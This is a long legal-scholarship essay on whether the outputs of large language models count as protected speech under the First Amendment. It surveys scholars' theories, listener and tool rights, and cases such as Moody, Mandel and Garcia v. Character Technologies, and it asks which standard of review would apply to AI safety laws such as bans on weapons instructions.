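Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on severe AI risks, argues that developers do not communicate through their models' outputs. His first reason concerns their aims. In his account, speaking through software means choosing a message and then working to keep the program from producing others. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state. Its designer wanted to comment on the banality of evil, and could use random events only if they did not contradict that message. Someone who builds a bot to repost praise of a politician also picks the message in advance.

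By contrast, developers of general-purpose models try to build a system that can write about almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had nothing to say. Claude once named Paul as its favourite Beatle in a reply to Salib, and this would not be a malfunction even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George. An output will sometimes match its developer's opinion, but Salib compares this to a stopped watch showing the right time twice a day.

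His second reason is that developers would find it very difficult, technically, to make a model deliver a particular message even if they wanted to. A language model needs an enormous amount of text before it can write coherently, and that text makes it able to express nearly any view. Developers then adjust it by training it on people's ratings of its answers or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Salib says these methods can instil values, knowledge or a style, which are too general to be a message. A model with Buddhist values would still discuss the weather and the history of the Yucatán. He compares the developer to a mother who has taught her child to be kind. When the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody takes this as a statement by the mother, who may dislike Jennifer.

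Being a corporation does not help the developer either. Salib reads *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which protected corporate spending on political speech, as holding that companies have speech rights because the people who make them up do. On that reading, if none of OpenAI's people speak through an output, OpenAI doesn't either.

Stuart Minor Benjamin argued in 2013 that search results and much else that algorithms produce count as speech, but he left room for a different answer if an algorithm one day stopped reflecting human decisions about what to produce. Salib thinks generative AI has reached that point. In his view, courts would still protect people's interests in hearing what a model produces and in using it as a tool for their own speech, though less strongly.

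### Speech certainty and communicative intent

Other scholars reach a similar result with arguments that leave less protection in place. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) propose that words are someone's speech only if that person knows for certain, when speaking, what the words are. They imagine two social networks meant to accept only photographs of plums. The programmer of PlumsUp writes a rule that publishes any image that is at least 70 per cent purple, while the programmer of PlumGPT trains a model to recognise plums. Both networks mistakenly publish some photographs of other fruit. The PlumsUp programmer can explain every mistake because she wrote the rule. The PlumGPT programmer did not write her network's rule, cannot fully explain it and cannot predict when it will fail, so Austin and Levy say that what her network publishes is not her speech.

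They add that it would fail both parts of the *Spence* test. The programmer cannot intend to convey a message through conduct she cannot foresee, and a user who sees an eggplant in the feed will not understand that the programmer disapproves of eggplants.

Their example also exposes a weakness in the theory. PlumGPT identifies 88 per cent of photographs correctly, which is better than PlumsUp's colour rule. Its programmer gets closer to what she wanted, yet she loses the constitutional protection that the PlumsUp programmer keeps. The PlumsUp programmer knows her rule but not which photographs people will upload, so the theory seems to depend more on who wrote the rule than on certainty about the words. It would also exclude some recognised art. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951) is a composition for twelve radios, and neither Cage nor the performers could know what the stations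 would be broadcasting.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, focus on the model instead of the programmer and argue that its outputs are not speech because it predicts likely words without meaning anything by them. They limit the claim to large general models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and accept that an output may be speech if the developer directed the model to produce that particular output. An insignificant filter would not be enough, since otherwise every developer could add one and claim protection.

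This argument depends on a view of models' inner workings that has become harder to hold. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning also found that, when it writes verse, it often picks a rhyming word in advance and composes the line to reach it. "Predicting the next word" therefore no longer describes the process very well, although the finding doesn't prove that the model intends to communicate. Salib's argument is safer because it works even if models mean what they write.

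The choice of theory also affects users' rights. Salib treats an output much like the speech of a foreigner abroad, which Americans may have a right to hear. Atkinson and colleagues reason that if there is no speech, there are no listeners, so users have a weak right or none. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, a user could challenge the law directly as a listener under Salib's theory. Under Atkinson and colleagues' theory, the user would first have to persuade a court that some other principle, such as the rule against viewpoint discrimination, applies to something other than speech.

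### The developer as publisher

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company selects training sources and uses human feedback to produce reliable answers, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets procedures to print reliable news. The company works through data and algorithms, but Volokh and colleagues see no reason why that should change the legal analysis.

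They acknowledge difficulties. Companies do many things that affect what they publish, including firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. They say the question "may thus be hard" for outputs that nobody could predict, and they rest their case mainly on users' rights. Volokh takes a somewhat firmer position in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). He answers Salib that developers train models to favour some kinds of content and inhibit others, so the outputs probably reflect the developers' ideological perspective at least in part. Some developers advertise their models as "uncensored".

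Barthold, writing for TechFreedom, has fewer doubts that someone is speaking. He cites an episode from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He thinks this shows that the public understood the pictures as expressing opinions that Google controlled. The episode does show control, and it exposes a flaw in Salib's comparison with parents, who cannot retrain a child in a few weeks. But blame alone does not show that someone was speaking, since people also blame a carmaker for faulty brakes.

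The best legal support for the publisher argument is the *Moody* majority's view that compiling other people's speech is expressive. The majority thought Facebook and YouTube did this when they ranked, labelled or removed posts under their own standards. Barthold acknowledges that the Court did not strictly need this part of the opinion to send the cases back. A majority still joined it to guide the lower courts.

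*Moody* weakens Salib's point about the rootworm. The majority treated Facebook's curation of its feeds as expression, even though Facebook's managers have never seen most of the posts and nobody could summarise the feed's message. However, people wrote those posts, just as the author of an encyclopaedia entry on rootworms knows about them even if the publisher does not. A chatbot's answer is shaped by company policy but has no human author, and *Moody* did not decide whether the policy is enough for the answer to count as expression.

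Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about this problem. She thought that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a position they reject, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. But she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about decisions that even an AI's programmers do not understand. These four justices raised questions about content moderation and did not rule on text that a model writes.

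Barthold thinks the test Barrett hinted at is unworkable. Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, and an editor might choose an article by tossing a coin. He argues that a court should ask only whether the result is expressive, as long as there is a human choice somewhere in the chain. The coin is his best example, because courts do not examine how thoughtfully editors choose. The others are less helpful, because Pollock could look at the canvas before he exhibited it and human authors wrote the library's books. "Somewhere in the chain" is also a very loose standard, since it would make the mother responsible for what her child says about Aunt Jennifer.

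### Model specifications and constitutions

Several developers now publish long documents describing the character and conduct they want from a model. OpenAI calls its document a model specification, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In an early version of the technique, Anthropic's researchers trained a model with a list of written principles. Volokh and colleagues cited that work as an example of people carefully shaping what a model says, and Barthold cites the later constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

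These documents help the developer's case. The *Moody* majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no independent content standards, which suggests that such standards matter. A detailed constitution also partly answers Barrett's hypothetical, in which the owners gave an AI one vague word and left the rest to it.

Austin and Levy reply that even if their plum network called itself OnlyPlums and published an essay on the superiority of plums, the model's decisions would not become expression. They rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the armed forces' policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court held that this conduct was not expressive, because an observer would need an explanation to see its point. The comparison is imperfect because the law schools' explanation accompanied their conduct,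 whereas a developer that trains a model on its constitution uses the document to shape the outputs.

A greater obstacle is that the documents mostly prescribe general qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and fairness on divisive subjects, much like the Buddhist values in Salib's example. A company that trains its model to explain both sides of the abortion debate has made an editorial choice, but neither side's argument is the company's message. OpenAI also warns in its terms of use that outputs may be wrong or offensive and do not represent its views.

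How much a model's constitution helps therefore depends on the law the developer is challenging. If Congress required every model to agree that the 2020 election was stolen, one of Barthold's examples, a developer could use its written standards to show exactly what the law overrode. The constitution would help less against a ban on instructions for chemical weapons, because leading developers already train their models to refuse such requests, and a company can hardly claim that instructions it tried to prevent are its own message.

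A developer's First Amendment claim becomes stronger if the law demands more refusals than the developer would choose. Salib thinks an effective safety law would have to do this because developers' control over outputs is imprecise. He would penalise help with tear gas or rat poison as a margin of safety against far deadlier substances. A developer whose published policy allowed such questions could then argue that the state had overridden the developer's judgment about what to tell people.

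### The user

Sunstein regards AI as the user's instrument, so a government that stops someone from creating material with it is regulating a person, even though a machine generated the text. Mark and Scher similarly describe a model's text as an amplified form of human speech. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a camera. A user decides what to ask, as a person filming decides where to point the camera. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public, because the film lets people tell others what happened.

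Salib compares prompting a chatbot to asking a friend for a poem. In his example, Amber asks her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's because she wrote the poem. GPT-4 actually wrote the haiku at Salib's request, and he thinks his relationship to it is the same as Amber's to Betty's poem. People use chatbots to get something they did not already have, and they may reject what they get. A more detailed prompt narrows the possibilities without letting the user dictate the result.

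Salib accepts that users can make an output their own, which he calls adoption. Someone who chants a model's haiku in the street is speaking, and so is someone who reads a slogan a model has written and then posts it. He also accepts that a user who tells a model to repeat a text word for word may be speaking through it, although he considers this an odd use of an expensive machine. He argues that safety laws would restrict what a model generates but leave people free to publish whatever it has already given them.

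The haiku represents a short request fairly well, but it fits less well when someone spends an hour supplying arguments and rejecting drafts, then asks for a clean copy. By that time most of the ideas may be the user's, and a law that blocked the final draft would interfere with something close to dictation. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying protection cuts human agency out of a "communicative loop" in which people are indispensable. That objection is good when the user is composing an essay, but much weaker when the user contributes one question about nerve agents and wants the answer.

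### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to face this question said very little about it. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies. The defendants asked the federal district court in Orlando to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. They compared the chatbot to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

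The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia's lawyers cited the ruling on Blackie the cat to argue that speech must come from a person, and that the company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the main claims. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, "are speech", and she relied on Barrett's concurrence in looking for a human choice behind the words. But she concluded only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so headlines that she had denied chatbots free-speech rights overstated her ruling. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the case may continue. Conway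 left the company free to raise the argument again with evidence about how the model worked. She also let it assert its users' right to receive the output, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported, which is in tension with her doubt that the output was speech.

Barthold argues that Conway misunderstood *Hurley*. The parade's organisers had a right to hold a parade even if they did little or nothing to select the marchers, so he thinks an AI firm need not make a separate expressive choice about each answer. But the marchers were people with their own messages, so the case again leaves open whether anyone speaks when nobody wrote the words.

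A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at this point. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the company's request for an early appeal and described AI as an "integral and pervasive tool" for communication and knowledge. The parties settled in January 2026, leaving the speech question unresolved. Conway's order binds no other court, and even if it did, it would be weak authority because it only declined to decide the point.

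Barrett's question has had more influence. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) and a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok also relied on it, although both cases concerned social media.

Litigants were still arguing the question in autumn 2026. A widow sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he intended (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

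### Would people have to prove that they wrote their own words?

In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) warns that if courts held that a model's output is nobody's speech until a person adopts it, the burden of proving who wrote a text could fall on ordinary writers. Branum works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. She argues that a reader usually cannot tell from a text whether a person wrote it, a model generated it or both contributed, so someone would have to establish this if constitutional protection depended on it.

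The available tools do not reliably show who wrote a text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of machine-written text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors disproportionately flag the work of non-native English speakers. Digital records attached to a file can show which software altered it, but not who endorses its claims. Branum expects governments and platforms to settle for the easier task of checking whether a real person controls the account. People might then have to show identity documents or scan their eyes before posting, and would lose some anonymity. Even that would not prove authorship, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's essay.

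She also thinks courts might review such a scheme too leniently. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing sexual material online. Minors have no right to that material, so the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. A state could likewise argue that it was only screening out unprotected machine text and that the burden on human writers was incidental.

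Branum concedes that a law regulating a known chatbot provider does not require anyone to find out whether an unknown writer is human. If a statute requires OpenAI to make its models refuse certain requests, for example, everyone knows where the outputs come from. In a single lawsuit, a court can also examine the prompts and edits. Her objection therefore has little force against most safety rules for frontier models and applies mainly to laws about what circulates online, such as a labelling rule for machine-written election advertising.

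Under Salib's idea of adoption, someone who reads a model's paragraph and posts it is speaking, so in most cases the state would gain nothing by proving that a machine wrote it. Courts could also presume that a post is human speech and make the government prove otherwise, so that an anonymous writer would not have to prove anything. Branum identifies this choice of default as crucial.

Automated accounts are a harder case. Branum imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and then leaves it running for weeks. The volunteer had a message in mind but never saw the posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether courts could borrow from copyright law, where officials have spent years deciding how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a machine-made work. The Copyright Office could help judges decide what counts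 as a human contribution, but its procedure would be a poor model because people registering a copyright come forward and explain what they did, and an anonymous political writer should not have to do that.

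## Do readers and users have their own right to AI outputs?

If readers have their own right to receive what a model writes, courts may never need to decide how much a person contributed to it. Many free-speech scholars therefore think courts don't need to identify a speaker. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" without specifying whose, and most of the usual reasons for protecting speech also apply to the audience. Voters need information to govern themselves, and people looking for the truth need to hear arguments, whoever makes them.

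According to *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026), scholars who argue that users have their own right to AI outputs rely on the right to receive information and the right to create one's own speech. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a voting law is exercising the first right, and someone who asks it to shorten a letter to a newspaper is exercising the second.

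### Lamont, Stanley and Mandel

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the card came back within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him because people would be afraid to ask for such mail in writing. A schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might expect trouble for requesting something the government had condemned. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls *Lamont* the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's.

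The majority rested on the narrow ground that the addressee had to return a card, and it named no standard of review. Justice William Brennan, in a concurrence that two other justices supported, relied entirely on the addressee's right and left open whether foreign governments have any First Amendment rights. He said that only a compelling interest could justify limiting the addressee's right. The government claimed no such interest and argued that the card was a mere inconvenience, so the Court never had to weigh a serious danger against the right to read.

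In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home, citing the right to receive information and ideas together with the privacy of the home. Two years later, it held that the government could still prosecute someone for mailing obscene material to willing adults. *Stanley* therefore protects a person who already has the material but does not guarantee anyone a right to supply it. The ruling would help someone who runs a model at home and reads the results more than a company that sells access to one.

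Both sides in the AI debate cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) more than any other case. Ernest Mandel was a Belgian journalist who called himself a revolutionary Marxist. A statute excluded foreigners who advocated communism unless the Attorney General granted a waiver, and he refused one for a series of talks that was to include a conference at Stanford. American professors sued, asserting their own right to hear and question Mandel. The government replied that they could read his books or listen to him by telephone, as an audience in New York had done. The Court was reluctant to accept this, because face-to-face debate and questioning may offer something that books and tapes do not.

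The professors still lost, by six votes to three. Congress has very broad power to exclude foreigners, and the Court held that if the Attorney General refuses a waiver for a "legitimate and bona fide" reason, judges will not weigh that reason against the interests of people who want to hear the visitor. The Court thus accepted that listeners had First Amendment interests but declined to decide how much weight those interests should get.

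### The listener argument for AI

Massaro and Norton argued in 2016 that AI speech should be protected because speech is valuable to listeners and because government suppression needs to be limited, according to *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026). Neither reason depends on who or what is speaking. A government that controls what chatbots say about it can mislead the public much as it could by controlling newspapers.

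Volokh and colleagues consider the listener's interest the strongest argument for protecting outputs. They point out that the Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. A state that banned Machiavelli would violate his readers' rights, even though courts say that dead people have no constitutional rights. They argue that outputs can be protected even if a model does not believe what it writes, because the law also protects devil's advocates and people who impartially recount what others have said.

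Courts give commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than other speech. The Court reasoned that advertisers can easily check claims about their own products and that the profit motive will keep them advertising despite regulation. Volokh and colleagues doubt that either reason applies to most AI output, so they don't think the comparison with advertising weakens their case.

Sunstein imagines a law that reads, "No bot may speak ill of the president." He finds it abhorrent that the government could pass such a law merely because bots have no rights, and considers three ways to avoid that result. First, a court could say that the First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination whoever the speaker is, but a violation requires that someone's rights were infringed. Second, it could rely on the rights of the people who build or use the AI. That works in many cases, but less well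 when the AI acts on its own, since a government that silenced Frankenstein's monster would probably not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. Third, it could rely on the rights of the people who want to hear what the bot says.

Sunstein finds support for this last approach in *Mandel*. He reads the case as requiring an adequate justification for any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even if the speaker has no rights. He applies this principle to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random when shaken. In his view, a law requiring it to give favourable answers to questions about the president's decisions would be unconstitutional. Yet his abstract describes whether listeners have rights to AI speech as unanswered. That is a fairer summary of the law than his reading of *Mandel*, because the government won that case without the Court weighing its reasons.

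A right to receive information can also support regulation. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court relied on the public's right to receive ideas when it upheld the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air opposing views on public issues. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a similar argument could justify requiring chatbots to present contrasting answers or barring them from spreading misinformation. Courts have allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of other media, so *Red Lion* may not extend to AI. But anyone who opposes AI regulation solely on the basis of listeners' interests has to explain why the government may not regulate to serve those interests.

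### AI as a tool for one's own speech

People also use models to draft text to edit and publish, to fill gaps in their own writing, or to summarise research before writing about it. Volokh and colleagues compare a model used in these ways to a camera, which the First Amendment protects because it makes later speech possible. They place AI in a line of technologies that began with the printing press and includes film, cable television and the internet.

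This argument does not require the user to be the author of the output. Brown reports the philosopher Sarah Fisher's view that users control too few of the details to count as sole authors, so AI-generated content deserves less protection than human writing. That is a reasonable objection to calling the output the user's own speech when the model generates it. But a photographer does not choose every detail of a street scene either, and can still use the camera to tell people what happened there.

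The camera comparison is better evidence that the First Amendment applies than of how strong the protection is. In *AI And Free Speech*, her podcast with Volokh, the law professor Jane Bambauer says that courts' protection of recording remains surprisingly uneven. Some judges stress that the recording was for political speech, or that the person making it expected a broad audience. In 2012, the Seventh Circuit ruled against Illinois's use of its eavesdropping law to stop people recording the police. It found that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, but did not establish that strict scrutiny applies to tools.

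### Salib's weaker protection

Salib argues that a model's output is like the speech of a foreigner abroad, so a law restricting it affects only the rights of listeners. He thinks the First Amendment protects listeners less strongly than speakers, so a legitimate, genuine reason would be enough to uphold the law. If a court instead treated the output as a tool, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. Most well-drafted safety laws would survive either test.

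On the regulation of tools, Salib cites cases on loudspeakers, television cables and sleeping in parks. The rules in those cases applied regardless of what anyone was saying, but a rule against weapons instructions depends on content. He therefore also relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law for adult cinemas and treated it as content-neutral because the city's aim was to prevent crime in the surrounding area. The comparison is strained. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because a reader can follow it, whereas the city was not worried that audiences would follow instructions in the films.

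Salib's main authority on listeners' rights is *Mandel*. Sunstein attributes the government's victory there to its special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser whom the government wanted to deport over his communist connections. Both cases concerned immigration, so Salib thinks the outcomes must have differed because the organiser had First Amendment rights and Mandel did not. But the organiser already lived in the United States, while Mandel was asking to enter, so the government's power to refuse entry could explain the difference just as well.

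Salib also relies on *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a prison case. California barred journalists from interviewing prisoners of their choosing face to face, and the Court upheld the rule because such interviews had made some prisoners influential and caused disciplinary problems. Salib reasons that the prisoners had no right to speak in this way, so only the journalists' right to listen remained, and the Court reviewed the rule leniently. But courts usually defer to officials on prisons, as they do on immigration.

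*Procunier v. Martinez*, a second prison case from the same year, fits Salib's theory less well. The Court struck down rules for censoring prisoners' letters. It required officials to show an important interest and to restrict no more than necessary, though it has since applied a more lenient test to mail entering prisons. Salib says the prisoners had rights as speakers. But two years later, in a passage that Volokh and colleagues quote, the Court said it had not needed to assess the prisoners' rights in *Martinez* because the censorship equally infringed the rights of the people they wrote to. Salib also distinguishes *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That reading fits the majority's concern about the reply card but not Brennan's concurrence, and in *Mandel* the Court listed *Lamont* among its cases on the right to receive information.

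Salib has a stronger argument when he denies that listeners can count on strict scrutiny. The clearest example of a court applying that test while emphasising the audience is *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had barred companies from spending money to influence most referendums, and the Court required the state to show a compelling interest, partly because the public would lose access to information and debate. But the bank itself wanted to speak, and its officers had chosen what to say. None of the leading cases that the two sides cite applied strict scrutiny where only the listener had rights.

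Listeners may also lose when a court does examine the law closely. In 2011 a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Lawrence Lessig argues from this case that political speech is not always protected just because it has an audience. Volokh and colleagues reply that the case reflects special rules about foreigners' role in elections.

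The cases therefore do not establish a general test for laws that affect only listeners. No decision applies Salib's lenient standard to ordinary readers outside a prison or an immigration dispute, and only a concurrence supports the strict standard his opponents favor.

### Whether there must be a human speaker

In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers won the right to see advertisements for prescription drug prices. The Court said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and in that case pharmacists wanted to advertise. *Of Slop and Swarms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the other leading cases on listeners also involved human communications. It cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive rhesus macaques, even though the monkeys communicate through calls and expressions.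 Mark and Scher similarly argue that the crash of a tree falling in a forest does not become speech because someone hears it.

The description of the cases is accurate, but none of them had to decide whether a machine could take the human speaker's place. The comparison to a falling tree doesn't settle the question either, because a model, unlike a falling tree, can explain a tax law or answer a follow-up question. Salib himself thinks people can benefit as much from a model's political claims and scientific hypotheses as from a foreign academic's. The willing-speaker requirement also makes sense as a limit on what listeners can demand, since the First Amendment does not oblige anyone to tell them things. A developer that wants to provide a model's answers is willing, even if it is not the speaker.

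*Of Slop and Swarms* also argues that models recombine human writing that people can usually read for themselves. The government made much the same argument about Mandel's books, and the Court was reluctant to accept it because readers cannot question a book. A chatbot can take questions from its users and respond to a problem that nobody has written about.

A listener must also show a concrete injury before a court will hear the case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users made a general claim that the government had interfered with their right to listen. The Supreme Court rejected it because they lacked a specific connection to a speaker whose posts the government had suppressed. A person who asks a particular model a question and gets a legally required refusal would have a better claim. The developer might also sue on users' behalf, since the judge in the Character.AI case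 let the company assert its users' right to receive outputs.

Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones think lawyers give too much importance to the puzzle about speakers. In *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), they argue that asking how AI-generated speech disrupts the law is a mistake, because different fields of law treat the same system as different things. First Amendment law is concerned with speech and a speaker, so a machine without human intentions is a problem. Consumer protection law is concerned with a business and its customers, and risk regulation with a hazardous system, and neither needs the machine to have intentions. On this view, deciding how to govern AI shouldn't start with whether an output is speech. Legislators can use that advice when they choose the harm a law should address, but a judge will still have to decide whether the output is speech if a developer raises the First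 Amendment as a defence.

### Two laws that depend on what a model says

Suppose Congress passes two laws. The first forbids developers to offer a model that criticises the federal government, and the second forbids them to offer one that gives detailed, usable help with making a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Nearly everyone in this debate would strike down the first law, and many would uphold the second. Both restrict what a model may tell its users, so each theory has to explain why they should be treated differently.

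If outputs are not speech, as Atkinson and colleagues argue, the weapons law raises little First Amendment difficulty, but the law against criticism might not raise much either. A court might still apply the rule against viewpoint discrimination from *R.A.V.*, although the insults in that case came from people. Or it could find that Congress was really trying to silence the people who build or use models.

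A court following Salib could uphold the weapons law because preventing mass murder is a legitimate reason for it. It would have more trouble striking down the law against criticism, because the government won in *Mandel* while relying on a statute aimed at a particular political doctrine. Salib acknowledges that viewpoint-based restrictions seem "especially pernicious" even when only listeners have rights, and suggests that on this point *Mandel* may depend on its immigration setting. That explanation would let a court strike down the law, but Salib rejects it when he uses *Mandel* to support a lenient test. Congress could also disguise its purpose, perhaps by banning outputs that "undermine confidence in elections". Salib would not accept a pretext, so a court following him would have to examine the government's motives more closely than the Court did in *Mandel*.

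For Sunstein and for Volokh and colleagues, the law against criticism is easy to strike down because it deprives people of one side of a political argument. The weapons law is harder for them to address. Both would apply the existing First Amendment exceptions to AI, but a model that answers a curious student's question about a nerve agent is not soliciting a crime or defaming anyone. To defend the weapons law, they would need to fit detailed weapons instructions within an exception or show that the law survives strict scrutiny. They could not simply say that the information is worthless to listeners, since a formula for a chemical weapon may be both true and new.

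The tool argument separates the two laws more easily. Banning criticism takes a writing tool away from people on one side of a debate. Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon usually wants to make it, and the instructions contribute little to anything they plan to say. A novelist or historian might want to write about the weapon, but would rarely need exact quantities and laboratory steps.

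Bambauer prefers to ask what the government is doing and why, an approach she credits to Justice Elena Kagan's work as a law professor. If Congress banned criticism, it would be acting out of fear that people might be persuaded; if it banned help with weapons, it would be acting out of fear that people might be killed. Bambauer would still apply the First Amendment to both laws, because the weapon causes harm only after someone has read the instructions and acted on them. The difference in purpose would matter when a court decided whether the government had justified each law.

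That chain of events changes if the model acts as an agent and carries out the steps itself. Salib expects AI systems to control laboratory robots that can make dangerous substances. A model's command to a robot doesn't give anyone information or an argument, so a user could hardly claim a right to receive it. The court in *Corley*, the DVD case, likewise treated a programmer's commands to a computer as something other than speech. A law that stopped models from ordering the ingredients or running the equipment would therefore be easier to defend against a listener's claim than one that stopped them from answering questions.

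## Which standard of review applies to a safety rule, and what evidence it requires

Suppose a court accepts that people have some right to a model's answers, and a state then forbids developers to offer a model that gives detailed, usable help with making a pathogen. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would probably win if it had reasonable evidence of the danger. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to prove the danger and show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it would probably lose.

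### Capability or content

SB 1047's defenders in Lawfare would say that this rule targets a hazardous capability, that the loss of some text is a side effect, and that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny. They expect to show easily that the goal is important enough, since the Supreme Court has accepted goals as modest as preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime.

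Lyons looks at where the harm comes from. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a Marine's father sued protesters who picketed near his son's funeral with anti-gay signs. He relied on a rule against inflicting emotional distress that doesn't mention any topic, but the Court protected the protesters because the distress came from what their signs said. Lyons thinks the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death was similar, because his mother's lawyers complained of faulty design but the harm she alleged came from the chatbot's words. In the DVD case, *Corley*, the harm came from a computer running the program, whether or not anyone read it. By this reasoning, a ban on pathogen recipes is content-based, because a recipe does nothing until someone reads it.

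A recipe, however, equips its readers rather than upsetting or persuading them, and a state can want to stop that without caring about anyone's opinions. The government made a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal statute made it a crime to give "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations, and the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two of them, one Kurdish and one Tamil, to use international law and petition the United Nations. The government said that the statute regulated conduct and had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Cole (2013), who represented the challengers, recounts that the justices unanimously rejected that argument. Whether the challengers broke the law depended on what they said to the two groups, so the law was content-based as applied to them.

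The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) suggests a practical way to tell content-based laws from content-neutral ones. Congress had banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court found the ban content-neutral partly because TikTok could not avoid it by changing what appeared on the platform. A developer could avoid the pathogen rule by changing what its model tells people, so that rule looks content-based. A rule requiring every developer above a computation threshold to guard its weights against theft would look content-neutral, because changing the model's outputs would not exempt a developer.

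Calling the target a "function" may not help the state either. The *TikTok* opinion cites the *Holder* statute as an example of a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose, and it treats that as a form of content regulation. An earlier billboard case, *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), weakens this point slightly, because the Court held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. But Austin's rule depended on whether a sign advertised something located on the same premises, regardless of the sign's subject, while a rule about answers on pathogens would depend on their subject.

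Many proposed safety rules fall in between. They require a developer to test whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties, and to withhold it or add safeguards if it could. Testers may ask the model questions and grade its answers, or give it tools and observe what it accomplishes. The more a statute's definition of danger depends on graded answers, the more the statute resembles a rule about content. On the present cases, the critics have the better argument about rules on what a model may tell its users, and the safety-focused researchers have the better argument about rules on security, computation and what a model can do with tools.

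### Incitement, aid to crime and instructions

If the milder test does not apply, a state may argue that weapons instructions are unprotected speech. Showing that they are dangerous is not enough to establish this. The Supreme Court majority in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) repeated that a legislature may not create a new category of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its harm. The state must show that the instructions fall within an existing exception, or offer persuasive evidence of a long tradition, not yet recognised by courts, of banning such speech.

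Incitement, the best-known exception for dangerous speech, is poorly suited to model outputs. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A model's list of reagents is not a call to act, and the user might need months to make anything with them.

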